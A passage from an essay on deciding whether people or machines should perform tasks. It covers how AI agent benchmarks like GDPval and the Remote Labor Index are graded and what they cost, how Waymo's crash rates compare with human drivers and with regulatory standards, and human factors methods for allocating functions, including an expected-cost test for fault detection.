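This can happen whenever people's answers define what is correct. A machine can then match the people who wrote the key but never surpass them, so the rule could never favour it on quality. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong introduces the opposite bias, because it can raise the machine's score but not lower it. This probably did little harm in the physics test, since most answers were long numbers and an agent was unlikely to match an error in the key by chance. In a yes-or-no task such as spotting a fracture on an X-ray, the machine and the key could easily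 share mistakes, so a third person should recheck the cases where they disagree and a sample of those where they agree, without knowing who gave which answer.

### Average and worst cases

A person and a machine can have the same average error but make very different mistakes. A machine that overestimates the cost of every car repair by 3% has the same average error as a mechanic who gets nineteen estimates in twenty exactly right and is 60% off on the twentieth. The garage can correct the machine's estimates by lowering them all slightly, but it can't correct the mechanic's without knowing which one is wrong.

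Fitts and colleagues called these constant and variable errors, and they treated variability as a warning sign in itself. A designer should therefore look at the spread of results and the worst results as well as the average. GPT-5.5's score on GDPval implies that graders preferred the professional's work in about 15% of comparisons. The model could have lost those comparisons because of a slightly clumsy layout or an invented figure in a budget, and the score would be the same either way.

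It also matters whether anyone will notice a failure. On one physics problem, Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly hit its output limit and produced no valid answer. On another, it gave a wrong account of how fast an infinite series converges. Anyone can see that an answer is missing, but it takes a specialist to find the mistake about the series. The designer will later have to weigh different kinds of error against each other, and can do so only if the people running the test have recorded each kind separately.

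Machine errors may also come in groups. The agent built on the model GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web search and 26 without it, largely because in the web search run it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. An organisation that installs the same software at a hundred desks risks repeating one mistake at all of them, which is less likely with a hundred clerks.

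The size of the test limits how much we can learn about bad cases. A score of 49 out of 50 in a single run is compatible with a true success rate from about 90% to nearly 100%. That range is good enough for a physicist who will check the result anyway, but not for a function where one failure in a thousand is unacceptable. Even very large tests may provide little evidence about events as rare as fatal crashes.

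### Speed and cost

Because de Winter and Dodou counted speed and cost as part of performance, a designer who follows their version of the rule has to measure both, and the results can reverse the decision about whether to automate. Cost, for example, currently rules out robots for nearly all the physical tasks they can do. Robots can now do about three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings, according to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026). But they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and that share will take 40 years to reach 10% if prices fall as they have in the past.

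An attempt by AI software usually costs less than an attempt by a person. GPT-6 Astra's physics solutions cost an average of $2.33 each, against about a day of an expert's time. A usable result costs more than a single attempt because some attempts fail. When the Center for AI Safety tested Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than Fable 5.2, it allowed up to $150 per project, and 15.8% of the projects passed. If every attempt had used the full budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. Actual spending was lower, since the organisers set the limit so that most projects would not reach it, but these figures leave out the cost of finding the good results among the bad ones.

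Mazeika and colleagues call their separate measure of savings autoflation. For each project, they take the cheaper of the freelancer's price and the cost of an AI version that passed, then calculate how far the total falls. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent completes the first two for $10 each. The total drops from $1,000 to $720, a saving of 28%, although the agent completed two-thirds of the projects. This is a useful correction to the completion rate, because agents may succeed mostly on cheap projects. But the formula ignores money spent on failed attempts, so it gives the savings for a client who knows in advance which projects the agent will get right.

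Patwardhan and colleagues made a more realistic calculation for GDPval. In their main scenario, a professional asks the model for a draft, reviews it, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task by hand if no draft is good enough. They found that this could save both time and money. In a simplified version, suppose a task takes seven hours by hand, a review takes one hour, and the model takes negligible time. A single attempt then saves time on average if the model's chance of success is above one in seven. So a machine that fails on most tasks can still be worth trying, provided the reviewer reliably recognises bad work. If the review takes five hours, the chance of success has to exceed five in seven.

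### The test and the job

All three measurements come from tests, which stand in for the job. Each supports automating something narrower than a reader might infer from its headline figure.

The Remote Labor Index is the closest to real commerce, because clients paid for most of the work. A high score is a good reason to try an agent on a self-contained creative or technical project with a clear brief. It is weak evidence of how an agent would do on projects that involve talking to the client, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded them, along with physical work and work whose results take time to appear. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

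GDPval covers a wider range of occupations, but professionals devised the tasks for the test. It supports having a machine produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation when the instructions are complete. Brand and Burnham point out that in both tests the agent receives one fixed set of instructions and delivers one set of results, without asking questions, getting feedback or having to consider wider company policies. They expect agents that score highly to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

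TheoPhysEval supports giving an agent a well-posed calculation, even in a very specialised field. Research also involves building theories, choosing questions and turning them into something that can be calculated. Chandra and colleagues write that when a problem proves too hard, current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting one, and that they tend to propose new problems about uninteresting details. They acknowledge that this is an impression from experience, which they did not measure.

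The best remedy is to test the machine on the actual job. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, gave AI models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it expects of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) describes a later round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models look better on standard tests. Test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, they often calibrate a test against earlier AI instead of people, and developers sometimes train their models for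 the test.

One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and Epoch's staff both set the standard and did the judging. These limits hardly matter for Epoch's own decisions, because its managers need to know whether the machine can do Epoch's work. Another employer would learn more by copying the method than by relying on the result.

A designer also can't predict a machine's results from how hard people find the work, so each function needs its own measurement. On the Remote Labor Index, the agents' success rate was no lower on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

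### When a comparison expires

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen so quickly that most earlier results are now useless as a guide to current machines.

| Date | Best agent at the time | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best of those tested at launch | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

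A design firm that rejected AI in February because it failed on 96% of projects would have been right at the time. By November, the best model passed about ten times as many projects. With around 240 projects in the test, chance alone could move the latest score by about six points either way, much less than the change over the year.

Better models are only part of the explanation. The longer time limits, extra software and critic agent arrived over the same period, and no published result separates their effect from that of the models. The cause makes little difference to a firm deciding what to buy, but a comparison can become outdated even without a new model, because better tools around the old one may be enough to change the result.

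How soon to repeat a comparison depends on the gap between people and the machine and how fast it is closing. If people score 80% on a function, a machine scores 60%, and machines have been gaining five points a month, the machine could match people in four months, so the designer should test again before then. If the machine scores 10% and is gaining one point a year, there's no hurry. Whatever the schedule, the designer should test again if a new model comes out, the price falls sharply or the work changes.

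This kind of extrapolation works better if machines improve gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found little sign of sudden jumps in ability on narrow groups of tasks. Ability mostly rose continuously and across many tasks at once, so a function on which the machine narrowly loses today is a good candidate for an early retest. Progress has been less even on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects are mostly visual. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on it, and its successor scored 41.3%.

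A designer should also retest machines that are already ahead, since an update can make them worse at a particular function. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its new model, did not include GDPval results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran its own adaptation of GDPval and found that Astra scored about 45 points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual version of this scale, that gap means Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. Astra took fewer steps per task, which may partly explain its lower score.

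Frequent testing need not be expensive. An AI judge that ranks machines correctly but overrates them all can still detect changes, and human judges are needed only when it does. The tasks also need replacing from time to time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks are set at a time that has now passed, such as an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, and a model that can look up what happened has an unfair advantage on these. Solutions may also leak, as when one of the physics answers appeared in print soon after the test. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private for this reason.

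The human baseline is harder to renew because once a machine takes over a task, the people who did it move on or get out of practice. Within a few years there may be nobody left to compare the machine with. An employer who wants to be able to reverse the decision should have people keep doing some of the work and continue to measure their performance.

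## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

The human baseline for driving will remain available, because millions of people drive in the same cities as driverless cars and the police record their crashes. Driverless taxis have also covered enough miles for a much larger comparison than any test of office work. Lawmakers have begun to set driving standards for machines by reference to a human driver.

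Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its taxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Other operators publish few or no mileage figures, so nobody can calculate their crash rates reliably. The usual measure is crashes of a given severity per million miles, and a fair comparison with human drivers needs several adjustments.

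### Making the crash rates comparable

To compare driverless cars with human drivers, researchers have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. A driverless taxi company's records show how often its own cars crash, so the human rate must also be counted per vehicle. According to Waymo, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Using the first number would make human drivers seem to crash about 40% less often than they do.

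The comparison also needs to use the same definition of a crash for driverless cars and human drivers. Until June 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required driverless car companies to report crashes that caused even trivial damage. Drivers in California and Texas have to report a crash to the police only if the damage reaches about $1,000. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

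*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the definition matters. The researchers all worked for Waymo, and a peer-reviewed journal published the study in 2024. The table compares the same San Francisco taxis with human drivers in four ways.

| Waymo crashes counted | Human crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Result for Waymo |
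|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported | Police-reported, whole country | 16.5 | 4.1 | 4 times as many |
| All reported | Police-reported in the city, plus an estimate of the rest | 16.5 | 10.5 | 57% more |
| All reported, including when parked | Those that instruments recorded in human-driven ride-hailing cars | 19.4 | 64.9 | 70% fewer |
| Police-reported | Police-reported in the city | 1.7 | 5.9 | 71% fewer |

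The top row uses the method of a 2024 analysis by Cummings, which concluded that Waymo's cars crashed four times as often as people. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the method compares every scrape involving a Waymo car with only the more serious human crashes. The next two rows differ because nobody knows how many slight bumps human drivers have. The 57% could also be due to chance. The last row compares like with like, but it is based on only three Waymo crashes. Later studies therefore focus on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

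Even among injury crashes, NHTSA estimates that 32% are never reported to the police. Kusano and colleagues correct for this by dividing the human crash rate from police records by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with the correction and 71% fewer without it. The correction uses a national estimate, and the true share of unreported crashes may differ from city to city.

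The human and driverless crash rates must also come from similar roads. Drivers in San Francisco have more than three times the national rate of police-reported injury crashes, so a national average would be far too strict a benchmark for taxis that work there. Kusano and colleagues used human crashes from the same counties and left out freeways and heavy vehicles. Waymo's more recent figures also give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, but they do not adjust for the time of day. People crash more often late at night, so if the taxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the comparison makes the taxis look less safe than they are.

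The main comparisons count every crash, whoever caused it, including those in which someone ran into a Waymo car waiting at a red light. This is reasonable, because a good driver avoids some crashes that other people would have caused, and a car that brakes without warning may get hit from behind without being legally at fault. Responsibility can be examined separately through insurance claims. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

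### The results so far

In their first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 77%. They also had 80% fewer injury crashes, with an interval from 44% to 96%. This interval was wide because the cars had been in only four such crashes.

The same team's follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction from the human benchmark, at 96% (interval 87% to 99%). The overall reductions in injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments were statistically significant.

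By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the exact figure is uncertain, but the reduction is probably at least 85%.

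| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

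Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo car, and better software can prevent only some of those crashes.

The advantage varies between cities, mainly because human drivers' crash rates vary. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and only 65% below it in Los Angeles, although its own rates in the two cities are similar.

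### Independent checks and criticism

A company that studies its own product invites suspicion, even when it publishes its data. The most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) dealt with unreported crashes differently. The researchers read the reports that driverless car companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the 736 crashes that remained after exclusions.

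Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with an interval from 60% to 75%. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or might have been, the main cause in only 10 of the 64 crashes. They based this on short and sometimes censored descriptions, but they counted every "maybe" against the car.

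The institute found a much smaller advantage for Waymo in San Francisco, with 35% fewer crashes than human drivers. The difference from the earlier study comes almost entirely from the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found 1.56 Waymo crashes per million miles, close to the earlier 1.7, but their human rate was 2.4 instead of 5.9 because they used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's taxis worked mostly in the city itself, where streets are denser and crashes more common, so the earlier study's narrower benchmark seems fairer. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on two crashes.

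Teoh and colleagues also point out that a taxi driving to its next passenger has nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which makes the injury figures look better. Waymo replies that its injury count includes everyone in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The reduction in airbag deployments is as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty cars can't account for much of the advantage.

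Empty cars also add traffic. If Waymo's cars crash 82% less often per mile, they increase the number of crashes only when they drive more than about five and a half miles for each human-driven mile they replace. Waymo is therefore wrong to put the threshold at a rise of just over 80% in total driving. A taxi is unlikely to exceed the correct ratio when its passenger would otherwise have driven. When the passenger would have walked or taken a train, the taxi replaces no driving, so every mile adds some risk.

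The results are also limited in scope. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The published comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The cars can get advice from a remote employee in confusing situations, so the figures measure a service with some human help.

The results may not apply to other companies either. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared early driverless taxis in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. The human drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars had 14.1, and those of its rival Cruise had about 60. It isn't clear how minor a crash the human drivers had to report, but this can't explain the difference between the two companies. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October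 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

### What the record can show about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that a record without any proves little until a fleet has driven a great many miles. Suppose the fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile. Over n miles we expect rn deaths, and if they occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

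If people cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs 250 million death-free miles to show that it is no worse. The required mileage rises as human driving gets safer. NHTSA (2026) puts the American rate at 1.19 in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025, the second lowest on record. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that it fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026. The required mileage also rises with each death on the fleet's record. The upper bound becomes about 4.7/n with one death and 6.3/n with two.

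| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million | 399 million | 529 million |
| United States, 2025 | 1.10 | 273 million | 431 million | 572 million |
| United States, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million | 465 million | 617 million |
| Waymo's areas without freeways, 2021–2024 | 2.2 | 136 million | 215 million | 286 million |

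Even without a death, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 2025 requirement, and its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Whether to count this crash raises the problem of blame again. If the human figure includes every vehicle in a fatal crash, the fleet's figure must include this crash too.

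But the national rate is a poor match for city taxis because it covers rural roads and freeways and counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. The last row of the table is a better comparison. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Compared with that rate, Waymo has driven enough miles to show an advantage if its cars have been in no more than one fatal crash, but not quite enough if they have been in two. The company says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not publish deaths separately.

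The fleet's record on serious injuries is indirect evidence about deaths. A fleet that has 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death very probably has fewer deadly ones, though a machine could have few crashes and still make a rare mistake that kills. The total also combines many versions of the software, so the current version has a much shorter record.

### The average driver and the careful driver

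The human rates in these comparisons include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this standard far too low in its report on the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues accept that it is legitimate to compare machines either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. They also accept that a lower crash rate than the average does not by itself make a car safe.

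A driverless car can be safer than the average human driver but more dangerous than a careful, sober one. Suppose, for illustration, that careful, sober drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles, and careless or drunk drivers have 22. If the second group does a tenth of the driving, the average is 4. A machine with 3 would have 25% fewer injury crashes than the average driver and 50% more than the careful, sober ones. Whether it made the roads safer would depend on whom it replaced. Crashes would fall if it took home drunk people who would otherwise drive, but rise if it replaced sober, careful taxi drivers.

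British law applies both tests. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads will be safer than they would have been without them. The phrase resembles the existing test for careless and dangerous driving, in which British courts ask what a competent and careful driver would have done. Many real drivers fall below this standard at times. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so as of late 2026 the practical meaning of the standard depends on principles and approval procedures that do not yet fully apply.

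United Nations vehicle regulations, which many countries use to approve new cars, define a careful driver numerically. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and requires them to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. To determine what is preventable when another car cuts in, its guidance describes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, this driver travels about 19 metres before the brakes come on. The system is not required to avoid a collision that the model driver could not have avoided. UN members have since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving, which also refers to a competent and careful human driver.

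In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving recommended a statistical test. It said that approving such systems is justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving, "a positive balance of risks". Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving sets technical requirements for the vehicles and the areas where they may operate, but does not require companies to beat a particular crash rate.

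A car could pass the German test and fail the other two. It might prevent hundreds of drunk-driving crashes and still hit a child whom any attentive driver would have seen. In 2026 US investigators opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Judging such a case requires reconstructing what a careful driver would have done there, including how fast they would have approached the school, which average crash rates can't show.

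Nobody can yet measure the careful driver's crash rate directly, because there are no records of how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Waymo instead tests against a simulated driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. The missing data matters less while Waymo's margin over the average driver is so large. For careful drivers to do better than Waymo on injuries, their injury crash rate would have to be less than a fifth of the average. This is hard to believe, since careful drivers also get hit by careless ones.

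### How much better is enough

Regulators would face a harder choice if the margin were smaller. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They varied their assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in the long run in every combination they tried, in some cases more than half a million. Waymo cites the study in reply to people who would wait until the technology is perfect.

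If cars released early keep improving at least as fast as cars held back for testing, waiting leads to more deaths in the early years and never makes up for them. Kalra and Groves assume that driving on public roads helps the cars improve. Critics can answer that simulation and supervised test drives may improve the cars nearly as much, with less risk to the public.

Public reaction matters more. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. About 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 370 deaths a year, or 3,700 in ten years. If they were 90% safer, they would prevent about 3,300 a year. If a premature launch caused a backlash that delayed the 90% safer cars by fourteen months, the delay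 would cancel out ten years of early gains.

A regulator would also struggle to know that a car is 10% safer. A fleet with a death rate 10% below the 2025 national rate would have to drive about 22 billion miles to show an improvement with 95% confidence, some eighty times what Waymo has driven. The same test for injury crashes would take about 65 million miles, based on the human rate in Waymo's cities. Anyone who wants to permit slightly better cars therefore has to trust that fewer injuries mean fewer deaths. These miles also accumulate only after the cars are on the road. Kusano and colleagues say that companies cannot use crash records to decide whether a system is ready to launch, and have to rely on simulation, test tracks and supervised driving instead.

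Another objection is moral, and better data would not remove it. The people a machine kills are not the same people it saves. A software error may kill a pedestrian who would have been safe among human drivers and who never agreed to the exchange. Defenders of early deployment reply that the people who die while regulators wait did not agree to that either. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, sides with these defenders in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. Its chief executive complains that Americans expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

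Regulators can take a middle course between a full launch and a ban by allowing a few hundred cars in a few districts and letting the fleet grow as its injury record improves. This keeps much of the benefit of learning on real roads while limiting the harm a hidden fault can do. The argument over a 10% margin is largely out of date for Waymo on city streets, but it still matters for companies without a public record and for any fleet that moves onto freeways or into snow, where its earlier miles are little help in predicting how it will perform.

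## From the comparison to a decision

Waymo's lead over human drivers is so large that most ways of weighing it give the same answer. Other comparisons are usually closer. A designer who has measured both sides still has to ask whether the better performer is good enough, how serious each kind of error is, and what else the people and the machine could be doing. For some functions, the designer shouldn't compare scores at all.

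### Functions settled in advance

Price and Pulliam, in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, advise designers of nuclear plants and spacecraft to first assign the functions that leave them no choice. A machine has to perform a function if a regulation or policy requires it, if the surroundings would harm a person, or if the system must react faster than people can. An airbag, for instance, has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, too fast for a driver to trigger it. People have to perform functions that involve developing a strategy, detecting patterns or trends, or deciding what events mean and how much they matter. Designers sort the functions of the whole system this way, then those of its subsystems and their parts, until only functions that either a person or a machine could reasonably perform remain.

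Pulliam and colleagues turned this into a sequence of questions in their method for nuclear control rooms. They added two reasons for requiring a person, labour agreements and the need for people to decide what the plant produces and when it runs. They also ask whether the required person or machine can do the job. If people can't enter a radioactive room and no robot can inspect it, the designer has to divide the function differently or change the plant so that the room needs no inspection.

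Some of these reservations last longer than others. Price and Pulliam reserved pattern detection for people because computers in the early 1980s were bad at it. That judgement about performance no longer holds, and neither does much of the Fitts list. Limits on human reaction time will last because people are not getting faster. Legal requirements last until lawmakers change them, however well machines perform.

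An AI model can easily propose a production target for a power plant, so Price and Pulliam's claim that computers cannot set objectives is in one sense out of date. A designer can also measure how well a machine pursues a given objective. But nobody can show that a machine chooses better objectives than people do without first deciding what counts as better, and that decision is itself a choice of objectives.

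### Two scores instead of one

Each of the remaining functions needs two separate scores, one for people and one for the machine, because the designer needs to know more than which performs better. Pulliam and colleagues object to the common assumption that a machine must be good at whatever people do badly. People and machines are both very good at sorting objects by size at low speed, and neither is well suited to weighing many conflicting values against each other.

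Pulliam and colleagues plot these scores on a chart. The horizontal axis shows how well people perform a function, and the vertical axis shows how well a machine performs it, each running from unsatisfactory to excellent. Every function is a point on the chart, and a diagonal line from the bottom left to the top right marks equal performance. A designer who follows the simple rule needs only this line, assigning functions above it to machines and functions below it to people. Pulliam and colleagues add a minimum standard for people and for machines, and a band for near-ties, which produces six regions.

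| Region | Where it lies | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable for machines | Along the bottom | Leave the function to people |
| Unacceptable for people | Along the left side | Automate |
| Unacceptable for both | Bottom left corner | Redesign the function, or include it only as a last resort |
| People preferred | Lower right | Leave it to people, unless something else overrides this |
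| Machine preferred | Upper left | Automate, unless something else overrides this |
| Too close to call | Near the diagonal, above both minimum standards | Decide on other grounds |

The simple rule can fail in the bottom left corner of the chart, where even the better performer may be unacceptable. Suppose a hospital needs to catch 99% of errors in drug doses. Nurses catch 90% and a machine catches 95%. Under the simple rule, the hospital would automate the check and still miss one error in twenty. On the chart, neither is good enough, so the hospital should change the procedure, perhaps by having both check every dose or by buying drugs in packages that make errors harder to make. Pulliam and colleagues put piloting the earliest aircraft in this corner.

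The chart also corrects the rule near the diagonal, where people and the machine perform almost equally well and the rule would assign the task to whichever is slightly better. Pulliam and colleagues would instead have the designer consider cost, consistency with earlier designs, the available technology, and the preferences of the crew and managers.

Before turning to those grounds, they use the near-ties to give operators worthwhile jobs. The crew is already present and paid, so it makes sense to give them tasks they do well, as long as the tasks are neither demeaning nor too difficult. This work also keeps operators informed about the plant, as they need to be if they are ever to take over from the machine. For the same reason, the designer may provisionally give some functions to a machine and later return them to people.

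### No numbers on the axes

Pulliam and colleagues deliberately left numbers off the chart. They found no simple formula, writing that "there is no cookie cutter". Each score combines many variables, some of which nobody can identify or measure. Engineers can calculate much of what equipment will do, but they had few reliable equations for human performance and almost no data on mental work such as diagnosis. Designers also have to predict how a plant will perform before it exists.

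They recommended a panel instead, normally led by an experienced engineering psychologist and including engineers and human factors specialists. The panel spends only a few minutes on each function, because a plant requires several hundred decisions and the panel will revisit them several times. If the members disagree, the leader decides and records the reasons and any important objections. Afterwards, an evaluation team tests the whole set of decisions against a stricter standard.

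Designers can now quantify more of the chart, at least for machines that already exist, but no measurement determines what the minimum standards should be. Whether 99% is good enough depends on how much harm the remaining 1% does and how much people would pay to avoid it.

Without measurements, a designer can estimate roughly whether a function should go to a person or a machine from the kind of thinking it needs. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, arranges human work on a scale from practised skills, through following rules and reasoning from knowledge, to expertise. Machines are strongest at practised skills, provided that their sensors are reliable and uncertainty is low. An autopilot, for example, holds a steady course better than a pilot, whose attention fades after 20 to 30 minutes. At the other end of the scale, the captain of an airliner that lost both engines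 over New York in 2009 had to judge whether he could reach an airport, and chose to land on the Hudson River. Even then, the aircraft's automatic systems helped by calculating the best gliding speed.

This guide goes out of date as sensors and software improve. Cummings considered computer vision a serious obstacle to driverless cars, and Waymo has since built up its record on city streets. She also found that engineers usually try to automate as much as possible and regard the human operator as a disturbance to remove, and that observation has held up better. An unnumbered chart makes it easy for them to do this, which is a good reason to include people who aren't engineers on the panel. *Function allocation in complex systems* argues for involving everyone with an interest in the system, including those who pay for it and those who will use it.

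Human factors specialists have disagreed about whether formal function allocation is worth doing. In 1993 Robert Fuld, drawing on his own experience, attacked it as a frustrating way to design anything. In *The Future of Function Allocation* (1996), Hancock and Scallen wrote that his criticism had not surprised them, but that they were worried because nobody had answered it.

At its 1997 annual meeting, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society debated the proposition that designers can never allocate functions on a rational basis. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarises the debate. Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew argued for the proposition, and David Woods and Peter Hancock argued against it. Harold Price, who had helped to write the nuclear method, and Alphonse Chapanis, one of the psychologists of 1951,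 added comments. A conference on the same subject was held in Galway, Ireland, in October 1997, and its proceedings are titled *Revisiting The Allocation Of Functions Issue* (1997).

The proposition has some historical support. Price and Pulliam report that their company studied recent American military projects, whose rules required designers to allocate functions, and found none that had done so systematically for the whole system. This shows that the work is difficult or that designers neglect it, but not that rational allocation is impossible. A panel that states and records its reasons and tests the result is acting rationally even without a formula, and some narrow functions do have one.

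### The cost of each kind of error

Detecting faults is one of these functions. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, provide a test based on expected cost for choosing between a person and a machine. A detector's expected cost is the probability of each possible error times the cost of that error, summed over all the errors. A designer needs to know how common faults are, how often the person and the machine each miss them, how often each raises false alarms, and the costs of wrong decisions and benefits of right ones.

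Suppose a fraction p of all cases are faults. A detector misses a share m of the faults and raises a false alarm in a share f of the normal cases. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, then:

expected cost per case = p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

The designer calculates this for the person and for the machine and chooses the lower figure. (This version measures everything against a correct decision, so the benefit lost through an error is part of the error's cost.)

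For example, suppose 1 case in 1,000 is a fault. The person misses 10% of faults and raises false alarms in 1% of normal cases, while the machine misses 2% and raises false alarms in 5%. In 100,000 cases, 100 of which are faults, they would make the following errors.

| | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 999 | 1,009 |
| Machine | 2 | 4,995 | 4,997 |

The machine makes eight fewer misses than the person but raises 3,996 more false alarms. It is the better choice if one miss does more harm than about 500 false alarms (3,996 ÷ 8). A designer who counted all errors equally would give the task to the person, who makes about a fifth as many as the machine.

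| Cost of one miss, in false alarms | Total cost with the person | Total cost with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,999 | 5,195 |
| 500 | 5,999 | 5,995 |
| 1,000 | 10,999 | 6,995 |

If each false alarm wastes $20 of someone's time, the machine is the better choice when a missed fault would cost more than about $10,000. A person should watch for a fault that would ruin a $2,000 motor, and the machine should watch for one that would flood the factory.

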